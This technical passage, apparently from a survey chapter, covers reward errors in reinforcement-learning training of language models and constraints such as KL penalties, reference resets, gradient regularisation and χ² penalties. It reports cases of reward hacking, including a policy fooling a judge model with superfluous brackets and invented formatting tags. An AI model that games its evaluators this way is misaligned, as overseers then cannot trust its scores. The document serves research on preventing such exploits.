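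## Reward errors that cause stalls and reward errors that prevent them

A wrong score can lead a policy into an exploit, but it can also cause or prevent a stall. A reward error occurs when a response's proxy reward differs from its true reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify these errors by their effect on the true reward during policy-gradient training. Ranking accuracy treats all wrongly ordered pairs as equally bad, but in training the effect of an error also depends on how likely the policy is to produce the response and how the response's score compares with the policy's average.

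### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The examples assume that the best response earns 1 and that the policy currently averages 0.5.

| Reward error | Effect on the true reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful, because the policy can learn the exploit | An answer with invented sources earns 1.2 |
| A bad response that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall on it | A confident guess that deserves 0 earns 0.8 |
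| A wrong score lies below the policy's average | Usually benign | Gibberish that deserves 0 earns 0.2 |
| A response that the policy hardly ever writes gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | A worthless answer in Latin, written once in a billion attempts, earns 0.9 |
| A mediocre response that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial, because the policy avoids stalling on it | A half-finished program that deserves 0.8 earns 0 |

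With exact gradients and small steps, the average proxy reward never falls, so a response that starts below the average stays below it. Its exact score therefore matters little. For example, gibberish that starts with a negative advantage keeps a negative advantage whether it scores 0.2 or 0. The exception is when the proxy scores the best response below the average, because training then doesn't push the policy towards that response.

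Errors on rare responses stay harmless only for a while. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward. They prove that the probabilities the two policies give to any set of responses differ by at most ε up to time T if the misjudged responses start with a total probability of at most

2ε/(D·e^(10T)),

where D is the largest error and the responses share no features. For ε = 0.01 and D = 1, this limit is about one in a million at T = 1 and one in 24 billion at T = 2. The guarantee therefore covers only short training. By the two-response formula for policy gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.1% and earns 1 more than everything else makes up half of the responses after about 500 units of time.

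### How a mediocre response holds the policy

Shang and colleagues use an example with five responses to show how a reward error can be beneficial. The best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones each have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. One policy is trained on these true rewards, and another on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well. Integrating the equations for the logits gives the following comparison.

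| | Mediocre response scores 0.8 (correct) | Mediocre response scores −1 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance at the start | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Initial change in the best response's probability, per unit of time | −8.5% | +12.2% |
| Initial change in the average true reward, per unit of time | +0.23 | −0.0085 |
| Lowest probability of the best response | About 0.02% | 5% |
| Time until the best response reaches 50% | Over 30,000 | About 9 |

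With correct scores, the mediocre response crowds out the best one because it is much more likely, as in the earlier example with an adequate response and an excellent one. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time, and then hardly changes. With the wrong score, only the best response has a positive advantage, so its probability grows from the start.

For about the first 12 units of time, the policy trained on correct scores has a higher average true reward than the policy trained with the error, because it quickly replaces bad responses with mediocre ones. A developer who compared the two rewards in a short trial would therefore choose the correct scores, even though the policy trained on them later stalls.

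Choosing by reward variance at the start would lead to the same choice. The variance is more than four times as high with the correct scores, yet the policy trained on them stalls. Shang and colleagues explain that the variance collapses later, as the policy concentrates on the mediocre response. High starting variance therefore rules out a flat start, but training can still stall later.

### What the theorem guarantees

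The main theorem compares how long the two policies take to bring the average true reward within ε of its maximum. Let π₀ be the best response's starting probability. With the true reward, the time grows at least in proportion to π₀^(−14/13). With a proxy that gives the mediocre response the same score as the bad ones, it grows at most in proportion to π₀^(−1). The difference therefore grows without limit as π₀ approaches zero.

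The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and responses that share no features, as in a tabular softmax policy. It also requires the mediocre response to start with more than 88% of the probability. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best response must also start with a probability below about one in a million.

Even then, because of the constants in the bounds, they guarantee a difference for these rewards and ε = 0.1 only when π₀ is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The five-response example lies outside the theorem's conditions, but it is better evidence that the stall can be severe at ordinary probabilities. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their simulations with sampled gradients.

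### When responses share features

Real responses are related, so training on one also changes the others. Shang and colleagues model this by giving each response y a vector of features φ(y), from which the policy computes its logit. The logit then moves at the speed

π(y)A(y)·‖φ(y)‖² + Σ_{z≠y} π(z)A(z)·⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩.

The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive when two responses have similar features and negative when their features are opposed.

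If the best and mediocre responses have opposed features, every update that makes the mediocre one more likely also makes the best one less likely. The stall lasts longer, and from some starting policies training never gets past the mediocre reward. This can happen even when other parameter settings would make the policy produce the best response almost every time.

Similar features can have the opposite effect. A partly working program may share most of its code with a complete one, so learning to write the first may help with the second. Shang and colleagues prove that in some such cases the mediocre response causes no comparable delay. Giving it a very low score can then be harmful, because training that makes it less likely also makes the best response less likely, and the policy never gets close to the maximum true reward. The condition in their proof can hold only if the proxy scores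 the mediocre response below the bad ones, so giving it the same score as them does not trigger this failure.

A developer can't rely on marking down every mediocre response, because whether this helps depends on how the network represents the responses, which is hard to know in advance.

### Partial credit

The same question arises when a task has several requirements and a response meets only some of them. If only a complete solution is useful, partial credit gives a middling score to a response whose true reward is 0.

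Shang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each run, they added the same two writing constraints to 4,000 ordinary prompts. They trained the model for 1,000 steps using GRPO without a KL penalty, with 96 responses to each prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

One pair of constraints required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. When one constraint starts out much easier, as the verb does here, half credit for meeting one constraint can lead the model to learn only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because small differences in GPU arithmetic affected whether the model sampled enough complete successes.

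If 95 responses earn 0.5 and one earns 1, GRPO gives the complete success the same advantage it would get under the all-or-nothing reward, where the other 95 earn 0. Half credit does not weaken the training signal from a complete success, so the stall suggests that complete successes had become too rare to sample while the model was learning the easy constraint.

When the two constraints started out about equally likely, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same patterns with other pairs.

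Unequal difficulty does not always cause a stall. Another pair combined the verb constraint with an instruction to count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7, and a different pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. In both cases, the model was much more likely to meet one constraint than the other at the start, yet it quickly learned both with half credit. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed on such pairs, especially when the model almost never met both constraints at first. The researchers chose pairs to illustrate each kind of behaviour, so the results do not show how often partial credit hurts.

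These results fit those of Sun and colleagues, whose model began solving robot puzzles only after they trained it on partial rewards and then switched to rewarding complete solutions. Partial credit is most useful while complete successes are too rare to learn from, and it may do more harm than good once those successes appear regularly.

Other researchers have tried to improve partial credit. In programming, the simplest form of partial credit is the share of tests passed. If nine tests are easy and one is hard, a program that fails only the hard test earns 0.9, so passing that test would add only 0.1. *Beyond Binary* (2026) uses a weighted sum instead, since tests differ in difficulty.

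*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards intermediate points in a solution and gives credit for all of them once the model reaches the goal, so a correct solution that skips some points loses nothing. The paper proves that this reward has the same optimal policies as one that pays only for reaching the goal, provided some policy reaches the goal almost every time. This keeps the reward from permanently favouring incomplete answers, but it doesn't rule out a stall. In the constraint experiment, half credit has the same optimum as the all-or-nothing reward, and the model could still get stuck.

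### Choosing a reward model by its harmful errors

Shang and colleagues also used their classification to change how developers evaluate reward models. Unlike ordinary accuracy, their harm-aware accuracy compares the rejected response y⁻ with the policy's average as well as with the preferred response y⁺. It counts a pair as correct if

r(y⁻) < max{r(y⁺), average proxy reward of the policy on the prompt}.

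Suppose the policy's average reward is 0.5 and the preferred response scores 0.2. If the rejected response scores 0.3, harm-aware accuracy ignores the mistake, because training would discourage both responses. If the rejected response scores 0.6, harm-aware accuracy counts the mistake, because training would encourage that response.

To test the measure, the researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled response with the average of the others, and a KL coefficient of 0.01. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.29 for harm-aware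 accuracy and 0.14 for ordinary accuracy. With only 13 reward models, chance could easily produce a difference this large.

The table shows how much true reward a developer loses by picking the most accurate reward model, as a share of the largest gain that any of the 13 produced.

| Language model | Loss when choosing by ordinary accuracy | Loss when choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
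| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% |

Choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy gave better results for both Llama models and worse results for OLMo. Both improvements came from choosing the same reward model, so they are not independent. For the Qwen model, the two measures were nearly identical because very few of the wrongly ranked pairs had a rejected response that scored below the policy's average.

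Neither ordinary accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the worst result. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8% for all four language models. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest gain for OLMo, raising the true reward by 0.281. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the true reward fell by 1.945, and a GPT model that compared answers preferred the trained version to the original only 0.9% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy was nearly the same for OLMo (85.4%) and Llama (85.0%). A stall would have left the true reward roughly where it started, so the Llama policy must have exploited the reward model or broken down in some other way.

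Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicted the results even less well than accuracy on the training prompts. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help either.

### Exploits that are not the proxy's maximum

An exploit can keep true reward low for a long time even if an honest response has a higher proxy reward. In the example with five responses, if the one that scores 0.8 is an exploit with a true reward of −1, the proxy still gives its highest score to the best response. Within about 40 units of time, however, the policy writes the exploit in 98% of its responses. Its average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.78, while its average true reward falls from −0.90 to −0.99. The policy takes more than 30,000 units to reach the point where half of its responses are the best one.

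Checking that the highest-scoring response is good is therefore not enough to make a proxy safe. A developer also needs to check the responses the policy already writes often that score above the policy's average.

A policy stuck on a moderately rewarded shortcut needs a different remedy from one that has found the proxy's maximum. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows the difference in a small grid world, where an agent can walk four steps to a pit or eight steps to a goal. When the pit's reward is 5, the best policy is to walk to the goal, which is worth 6.38 after discounting, compared with about 4.0 for the pit. But the agent learned to go to the pit, because reaching it ended the episode before the agent could find the goal. The paper describes this as a failure of exploration and cautions against labelling it reward hacking. Once the pit's reward exceeds 7.774, going to the pit is the best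 policy, so better exploration would not help.

Nobody can compute the best policy for a language model this way, but a developer can score a known honest solution with the same proxy. If the honest solution earns more than the exploit, the policy has stalled, and demonstrations or easier problems may help it learn the honest solution. If the honest solution earns less, the developer has to fix the reward.

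*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a likely case of such a stall in a medical search agent. The reward combined a score for correct answers with a small score for correct formatting. When the agent received the formatting score regardless of correctness, that score rose steadily, while correctness fluctuated without clear improvement. A correct and well-formatted answer would have earned the most, so the agent had not reached the proxy's maximum. When the developers rewarded formatting only in correct answers, both scores rose.

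The starting policy also affects whether a reward error does damage. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural policy with a verifier that accepted some wrong responses. From one starting policy, the acceptance rate rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded period. From another, both rose, even though that policy also produced some wrong responses that the verifier accepted.

### Wider rewards and stronger exploits

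Since a narrow spread of rewards slows training, an obvious remedy is to widen it. But if the KL coefficient β stays the same, this also strengthens any exploit. Under the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, the odds of an exploit against an honest response are

(their odds under the reference policy) × exp((r_exploit − r_honest)/β).

Suppose the exploit starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and earns 0.1 more reward than the honest response. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it 0.27% of the time. If the developer multiplies every reward by 10 to speed up training, the exponent rises from 1 to 10 and the share of exploits rises to 96%.

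Multiplying β by 10 as well would restore the original optimum. The whole objective would then be ten times as large, which for plain gradient ascent has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10. A developer can therefore speed up training this way without making the exploit more attractive at the optimum.

GRPO automatically widens the gaps between rewards because it divides them by the group's standard deviation. If seven responses score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had succeeded and the other seven had failed. The division multiplies the gap by about 3,000. If the gap comes only from an error in the reward model, the policy learns from it as strongly as from a real difference in quality.

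Partial credit and extra rewards also widen the spread of rewards, but can introduce new exploits. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that graded rewards "trade a failure of signal for a risk of gaming". Verma trained a search agent on the sum of separate scores for matching the reference answer, citing evidence and searching efficiently. Late in the run, the reward held at about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Allowing longer responses did not prevent a later collapse.

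Verma then multiplied the extra scores by f·σ(f), where f measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. This factor is 0 for an answer with no overlap and 0.73 for a perfect one, so good search habits add almost nothing to the reward unless the answer is at least partly right. According to Verma, this stopped the exploit. The evidence comes from one practitioner's runs, and two evaluations of the final agent gave different average accuracies.

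This remedy can also bring back the original stall. If almost every answer has an overlap of zero, the factor removes the extra scores as well, and the agent again has nothing to learn from. Verma recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier problems, so that the agent gets some answers right before its other rewards depend on correctness.

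## Constraints that keep the policy near a reference model

A developer who cannot fix a flawed reward can still limit how far the policy moves from a model whose behaviour is known. The usual method is a KL penalty, which subtracts β from the reward for every nat of divergence from the reference policy. The best policy under this penalty is π∗ ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), which shows how much protection the penalty gives.

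### What the penalty does to a rare exploit

Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit once in a million attempts, and the exploit's proxy reward is 2 higher than that of every other response. The optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(2/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 485 million, and the exploit's probability rises to 99.8%. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000, and the probability rises to about 2%.

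The change is abrupt because of what a takeover costs. A policy that always writes the exploit has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. With β = 0.1 it pays 1.4 for a gain of 2, and with β = 0.2 it would pay 2.8. In general, an exploit that starts with a small probability p₀ and leads by Δ takes over if

Δ > β·log(1/p₀).

The logarithm grows slowly, so an exploit that is a thousand times rarer needs only 50% more reward to take over.

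A stronger penalty also prevents some ordinary improvement. The last column of the table shows a different prompt, for which the reference policy writes two answers equally often and one is better by 0.2.

| β | Share of the exploit | Share of the better common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 38% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0.015% | 62% |

The middle column would be the same if the rare response were a brilliant solution instead of an exploit. The penalty depends only on the probabilities under the two policies, so it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

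Moya and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to all pass-or-fail verifiers that accept some wrong answers. No correction based only on the policy and the verifier can guarantee that accepted errors become rarer without making correct responses rarer too. The verifier gives both kinds of response a reward of 1, so swapping which responses are correct and which are accepted errors would leave the training record and the correction unchanged. A correction that made errors rarer before the swap would therefore make correct responses rarer after it.

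The penalty can even restore an error. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with noisy verifiers, derives how it acts under natural policy gradient. If ℓ is the log-odds of bad responses and ℓ_ref is their value under the reference policy, the penalty changes ℓ at the rate

−β·(ℓ − ℓ_ref).

Suppose a verifier accepts both a correct and a wrong answer, and the reference policy writes each equally often. If training on other prompts has raised the correct answer's share to 90%, both answers still earn the same reward on this prompt, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards 50%. With β = 0.1, the correct answer's share falls to 75% in about seven units of time.

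Breaking the symmetry requires extra information about correctness. Moya and colleagues get it from audits, in which someone checks a sample of the accepted responses. They use the errors found to push the policy away from similar responses, but only in directions that don't change how fast the verifier's reward grows. The push must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pressure towards errors, and it can miss kinds of error that nobody audits.

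### Why the penalty slows learning

The same equation explains the delay. Under natural policy gradient, a response whose reward exceeds all others by Δ gains log-odds at the rate Δ − β(ℓ − ℓ_ref), where ℓ now stands for its own log-odds. The pull towards the reference grows as the policy improves. If a correct answer starts with probability one in a million and has a reward lead of 2, it makes up half of the responses after 6.9 units of time without a penalty, after 11.7 with β = 0.1, and never with β = 0.2.

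Long responses make the problem worse because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. If a policy drifts by 0.025 nats per token over a 1,000-token solution, the total is 25 nats. With β = 0.04, the penalty is 1.0, as much as the whole reward for a correct answer. The ProRL paper, which describes a method for long reasoning runs, reports that the penalty can come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates. Huang and colleagues cite this report and also prove that coverage can collapse despite a fixed penalty.

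Some recent training recipes drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model, partly because verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples. Kimi K2 was still trained with the penalty. Dropping it is riskier when another language model judges the answers, because a judge model is easier to exploit than a program that compares final numbers.

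### Replacing the reference during training

A reference reset periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. The penalty still applies, but it restarts from zero and measures drift from the new reference.

Huang and colleagues call their general version approximate policy mirror descent. Each round takes the current policy π_t as its reference and trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_t).

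The optimum of this round is proportional to π_t(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Training gets as close to it as it can, and the result becomes π_(t+1), the reference for the next round. If every round reached its optimum exactly, the policy after T rounds would satisfy

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)·exp(T·r(x, y)/β),

and its average reward would be at most β·log(C)/T below the maximum, where C is the coverage of the base model.

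The example that Huang and colleagues simulated shows why resetting the reference model gets past a stall. In it, a common runner-up with a reward of 0.8 crowds out the best response, which has a reward of 1. With a fixed reference and β = 1, even the optimal policy would average only about 0.50. With resets, each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the best response's odds against the runner-up by e^0.2, or about 1.22, and the average reward passes 0.99 after 24 rounds.

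Plain policy gradient favours the second-best response because the policy produces it more often. The optimum of each round depends on the rewards, not on how common the responses are, so it always raises the best response's share. Huang and colleagues also show that a strong penalty makes each round easier to solve. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum changes no response's probability by more than a factor of e, so the policy stays where the gradient is still useful. The reset then lets it move further.

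Real training only approximates each optimum, so the main theorem allows for errors. It requires the policy at the end of each of the T rounds to have a KL divergence from that round's optimum of at most

1/(64·C·T²·log(eT)).

The final shortfall is at most β·log(2C)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. With C = 6, β = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, this takes 249 rounds, each accurate to about six billionths of a nat. Practical recipes often take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, so the theorem does not cover them.

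For policies whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that a PPO-like method with resets but without clipping can meet these conditions. The number of gradient steps grows roughly with C/ε³, where ε is the target shortfall, while plain policy gradient with a fixed reference can need a number exponential in 1/√ε. The PPO-like method's advantage matters only when ε is very small. In the construction behind the collapse theorem, with ε = 0.0001, the PPO-like method needs about a trillion steps, ignoring constants in its step count, compared with 57 billion for policy gradient. With ε = 0.00001, the corresponding figures are 10¹⁵ and more than 10³⁴.

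Clipping plays a smaller part in this theory. It limits how many samples each round needs when some probability ratios become large, but it does not replace the penalty. Resets can't help if the policy almost never writes a good response, because C is then very large.

### What resets do to the protection against exploits

Each round limits the distance from the latest reference, but nothing limits the total distance from the original model. If each round is solved exactly, T rounds with a coefficient of β have the same optimum as one run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/T.

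With β = 1, the share of the one-in-a-million exploit described earlier is 0.0007% after one round, 2% after five and 99.8% after ten. A fixed penalty gives the same 2% with β = 0.2 and the same 99.8% with β = 0.1. In the stalled example, the policy needed 24 rounds to learn the best response, and an exploit like this one would have taken over by then. The proof that resets reach the maximum reward therefore also proves that they reach the proxy's maximum, whether or not that maximum is an exploit.

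Resets have done better in experiments than this suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, with a small learned reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the larger reward model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
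|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker fixed penalty did not produce the same gains. For Pythia-1B, five rounds of resets at β = 0.3 should have the same optimum as a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The two gave similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Lowering β in steps while keeping the original model as the reference also helped less than resets did.

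The two methods must therefore have reached different policies with similar proxy rewards, which can happen because real runs stop before reaching the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the late part of each round. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. Longer rounds generally gave better results, which is consistent with the theory, since it requires each round to be solved accurately.

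This is encouraging, but it doesn't restore the lost limit. The amount of optimisation that preference data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a run that keeps resetting the reference model without new data can eventually exceed that amount. A developer can guard against this by still measuring the KL divergence from the original model and checking true quality before each reset.

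### Penalising steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues then tried to get the benefit of the late part of each round directly. They argue that exploits are often sharp maxima of the proxy reward. An answer that fools a judge with a peculiar arrangement of brackets may fail if the brackets change slightly, while a clear and correct answer should still score well after a small change of wording. Their method, gradient regularisation, steers training away from regions where the reward changes steeply. It maximises

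J(θ) − (γ/2)·‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no reference policy in this objective, so the policy can move as far as it likes over gentle slopes.

The gradient of the penalty contains second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. The researchers estimate it by measuring the ordinary gradient twice. Write g(θ) for ∇J(θ). They take a tiny trial step of ε·g(θ) downhill, measure the gradient there, and return to update the parameters in the direction

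g(θ) − γ·[g(θ) − g(θ − ε·g(θ))]/ε.

Suppose there is one parameter, the slope is 2.0 at the current point and 1.9 at the trial point, and ε = 0.001. The reward is getting steeper on the way up, as it does at the foot of a sharp peak. With γ = 0.01 the correction is 1.0, which halves the update. If the slope were constant, the two gradients would be equal and the correction would be zero. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, however sharp, so the method works by discouraging steep approaches.

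In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the two copies of g(θ) cancel and the update is the gradient at the trial point. The second measurement adds little time because it reuses the same sampled responses. In one set-up, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

### Results against a KL penalty

The researchers compared gradient regularisation with a KL penalty on three kinds of proxy, using Qwen2.5 models. For the learned reward model, the table gives the share of answers that GPT-4.1 nano preferred to a reference answer. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

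| Proxy reward | Model size | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
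| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL results show why developers disagree about the penalty. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points when a rule-based check provided the reward, but prevented a collapse in accuracy when a judge did. Unconstrained training against the judge took the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 37.5% to almost no correct answers. In the smaller model's run, the policy learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation did best in every row of the results table.

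The rule-based reward also rewarded correct formatting. Without a constraint, training optimised the small model mainly for this easier part of the reward, while gradient regularisation gave slightly worse formatting and more correct answers. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of MATH questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without a constraint and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with gradient regularisation.

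The comparison is fairest for the learned reward models, where the researchers tuned the strength of both penalties. They repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with two more starting models and reward models. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, but resets did best with the most accurate reward model. In the mathematics experiments they tuned neither penalty, and the KL runs used a lower learning rate.

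A further test makes the explanation less certain. Strictly, the gradient at the trial point should come from new responses sampled there, or from the old responses reweighted. Both of these more faithful versions did worse on the summarisation task, with best win rates of 53.0% and 54.6%, against 58.4% for reusing the old responses without correction. Each result comes from one run. Fresh samples add noise, which may explain the difference, but part of the method's benefit may also come from something other than the stated objective.

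### Where the theory of sharp exploits stops

The theoretical argument is that penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters reduce the reward only slightly. At a flat maximum, similar responses rarely receive very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, any large jump in the proxy reward between them is an error, so few of these errors occur at a flat maximum.

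The last step comes with a bound. Call a pair of similar responses sharp if their proxy rewards differ by more than K, and suppose their true rewards differ by at most D, with D smaller than K. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2·(σ(K) − σ(D))²·P(sharp pair).

With K = 3, D = 0.5 and one pair in ten sharp, the excess is at least 0.022.

The proof treats a response as a point in a continuous space, chosen by a policy that adds normally distributed noise of fixed size. Text, however, has no natural measure of distance, and the true reward for a mathematical answer can jump when a single digit changes. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead of wording, but they do not prove that the result carries over, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

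The argument that sharp regions imply errors also doesn't rule out errors in flat ones. Moya and colleagues give the extreme case of a verifier that accepts everything. Its average reward is always 1, so the gradient and the correction are both zero, however many answers are wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour a flat exploit, though they know of no proxy that has one. The sufficiency reward that Arunkumar and colleagues tested looks like a candidate. Once an explanation cites enough features, adding or removing a superfluous one leaves its score unchanged, so padded explanations lie in a flat region where the reward is highest.

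Favouring flatness doesn't help with stalls either. On a plateau the gradient is already tiny, so the penalty has almost no effect and doesn't indicate which way to move to leave it.

### Measuring distance differently

The χ² divergence is a stricter measure of distance from a reference policy than KL, which uses the logarithm of π/π_ref and so puts only a light penalty on making rare responses much more likely. The χ² divergence averages (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, so a response that becomes a thousand times more likely has a squared term of about a million.

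If the objective subtracts λ times the χ² divergence, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·(1 + (r(x, y) − r̄)/(2λ)),

where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward, provided the formula gives no negative probabilities. The probability ratio now grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With λ = 0.1, the better common answer from the first table rises from 50% to 75%, about as far as with a KL penalty of β = 0.2. The exploit with a lead of 2 becomes only 11 times as likely, which leaves it at 0.0011% instead of 2.2%. But a rare correct solution with the same lead would also stay at 0.0011%.

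*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer χ². The argument starts from how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys because the two go together when people drive normally. A proxy counts as correlated if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. This definition is much less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which nearly every proxy is hackable, and it allows the proxy to be badly wrong about behaviour the base policy never shows.

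Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty must be stronger when the proxy and true rewards are less correlated. For agents that act over many steps, they compare how often the trained policy and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there. Comparing only the choices within each situation can miss a small change that leads somewhere the base policy never goes. For a single written response, the two comparisons are the same because the prompt is the only situation.

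The experiments tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and language-model training. In the first three, where agents act over many steps, penalising differences from the reference model in the situations reached gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in choices. The χ² version of the penalty was less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version, and often reached a higher true reward.

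### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the policy to maximise the lowest true reward consistent with a given correlation, c, between the proxy and true rewards. Both rewards are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and G is the trained policy's average standardised proxy reward.

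The worst case has a simple geometry. Treat π/π_ref − 1 as a vector whose squared length is the χ² divergence. Its component along the proxy has length G, so by Pythagoras the rest has squared length χ² − G². The most damaging true reward agrees with the proxy only as far as the correlation requires and otherwise points against this remainder. The guaranteed gain in true reward is therefore

c·G − √(1 − c²)·√(χ² − G²).

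The guaranteed improvement is positive only if χ² is below G²/(1 − c²). If proxy rewards are normally distributed, a policy that keeps the top half of the reference policy's responses by proxy reward has χ² = 1 and G = 0.80, so the guarantee requires a correlation c above 0.60. Keeping only the top 1% gives χ² = 99 and G = 2.67, which raises the required correlation to 0.96. The worst-case guarantee for a moderately accurate proxy therefore covers only mild optimisation.

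Liu and colleagues tested this objective in five environments. In one of them, a language model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and a model with 8 billion supplied the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those of the earlier χ² method, and competitive true rewards. The worst-case result is partly to be expected, since the method optimises worst-case reward. An ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly in the language-model environment.

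The correlation is the hardest quantity to obtain because a developer cannot measure it without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and chose the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. A value that is too low makes the policy more conservative than necessary. The guarantee also fails for behaviour that the reference policy never produces, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues excluded runs with such behaviour from the evaluation and separately reported how often policies produced it.

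### How the constraints compare

The table omits constrained preference optimisation, which adds a margin to the DPO loss and pushes the policy further from its reference.

| Constraint | Effect on stalls | Effect on exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong KL penalty, fixed reference | Slows learning and caps the attainable reward | Keeps an exploit rare if its lead is well below β·log(1/p₀) |
| Weak KL penalty, fixed reference | Slows learning less, but coverage can still collapse | Gives little protection against exploits with a large lead |
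| KL penalty with reference resets | Can carry training past a stall if the policy still samples good responses | Loses its limit on total distance with each reset, though it beat weaker fixed penalties in tests |
| Gradient regularisation | Supplies no signal on a plateau | Reduced exploitation of reward models and judges, but can miss or favour flat exploits |
| χ² penalty | Holds rare good responses back more than KL does | Holds rare exploits back more than KL does |
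| Training for the worst correlated reward | Makes the policy too cautious if the assumed correlation is too low | Guarantees a gain only for a sufficiently accurate proxy and a policy close to the reference |

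## Constraints on separate rewards and costs

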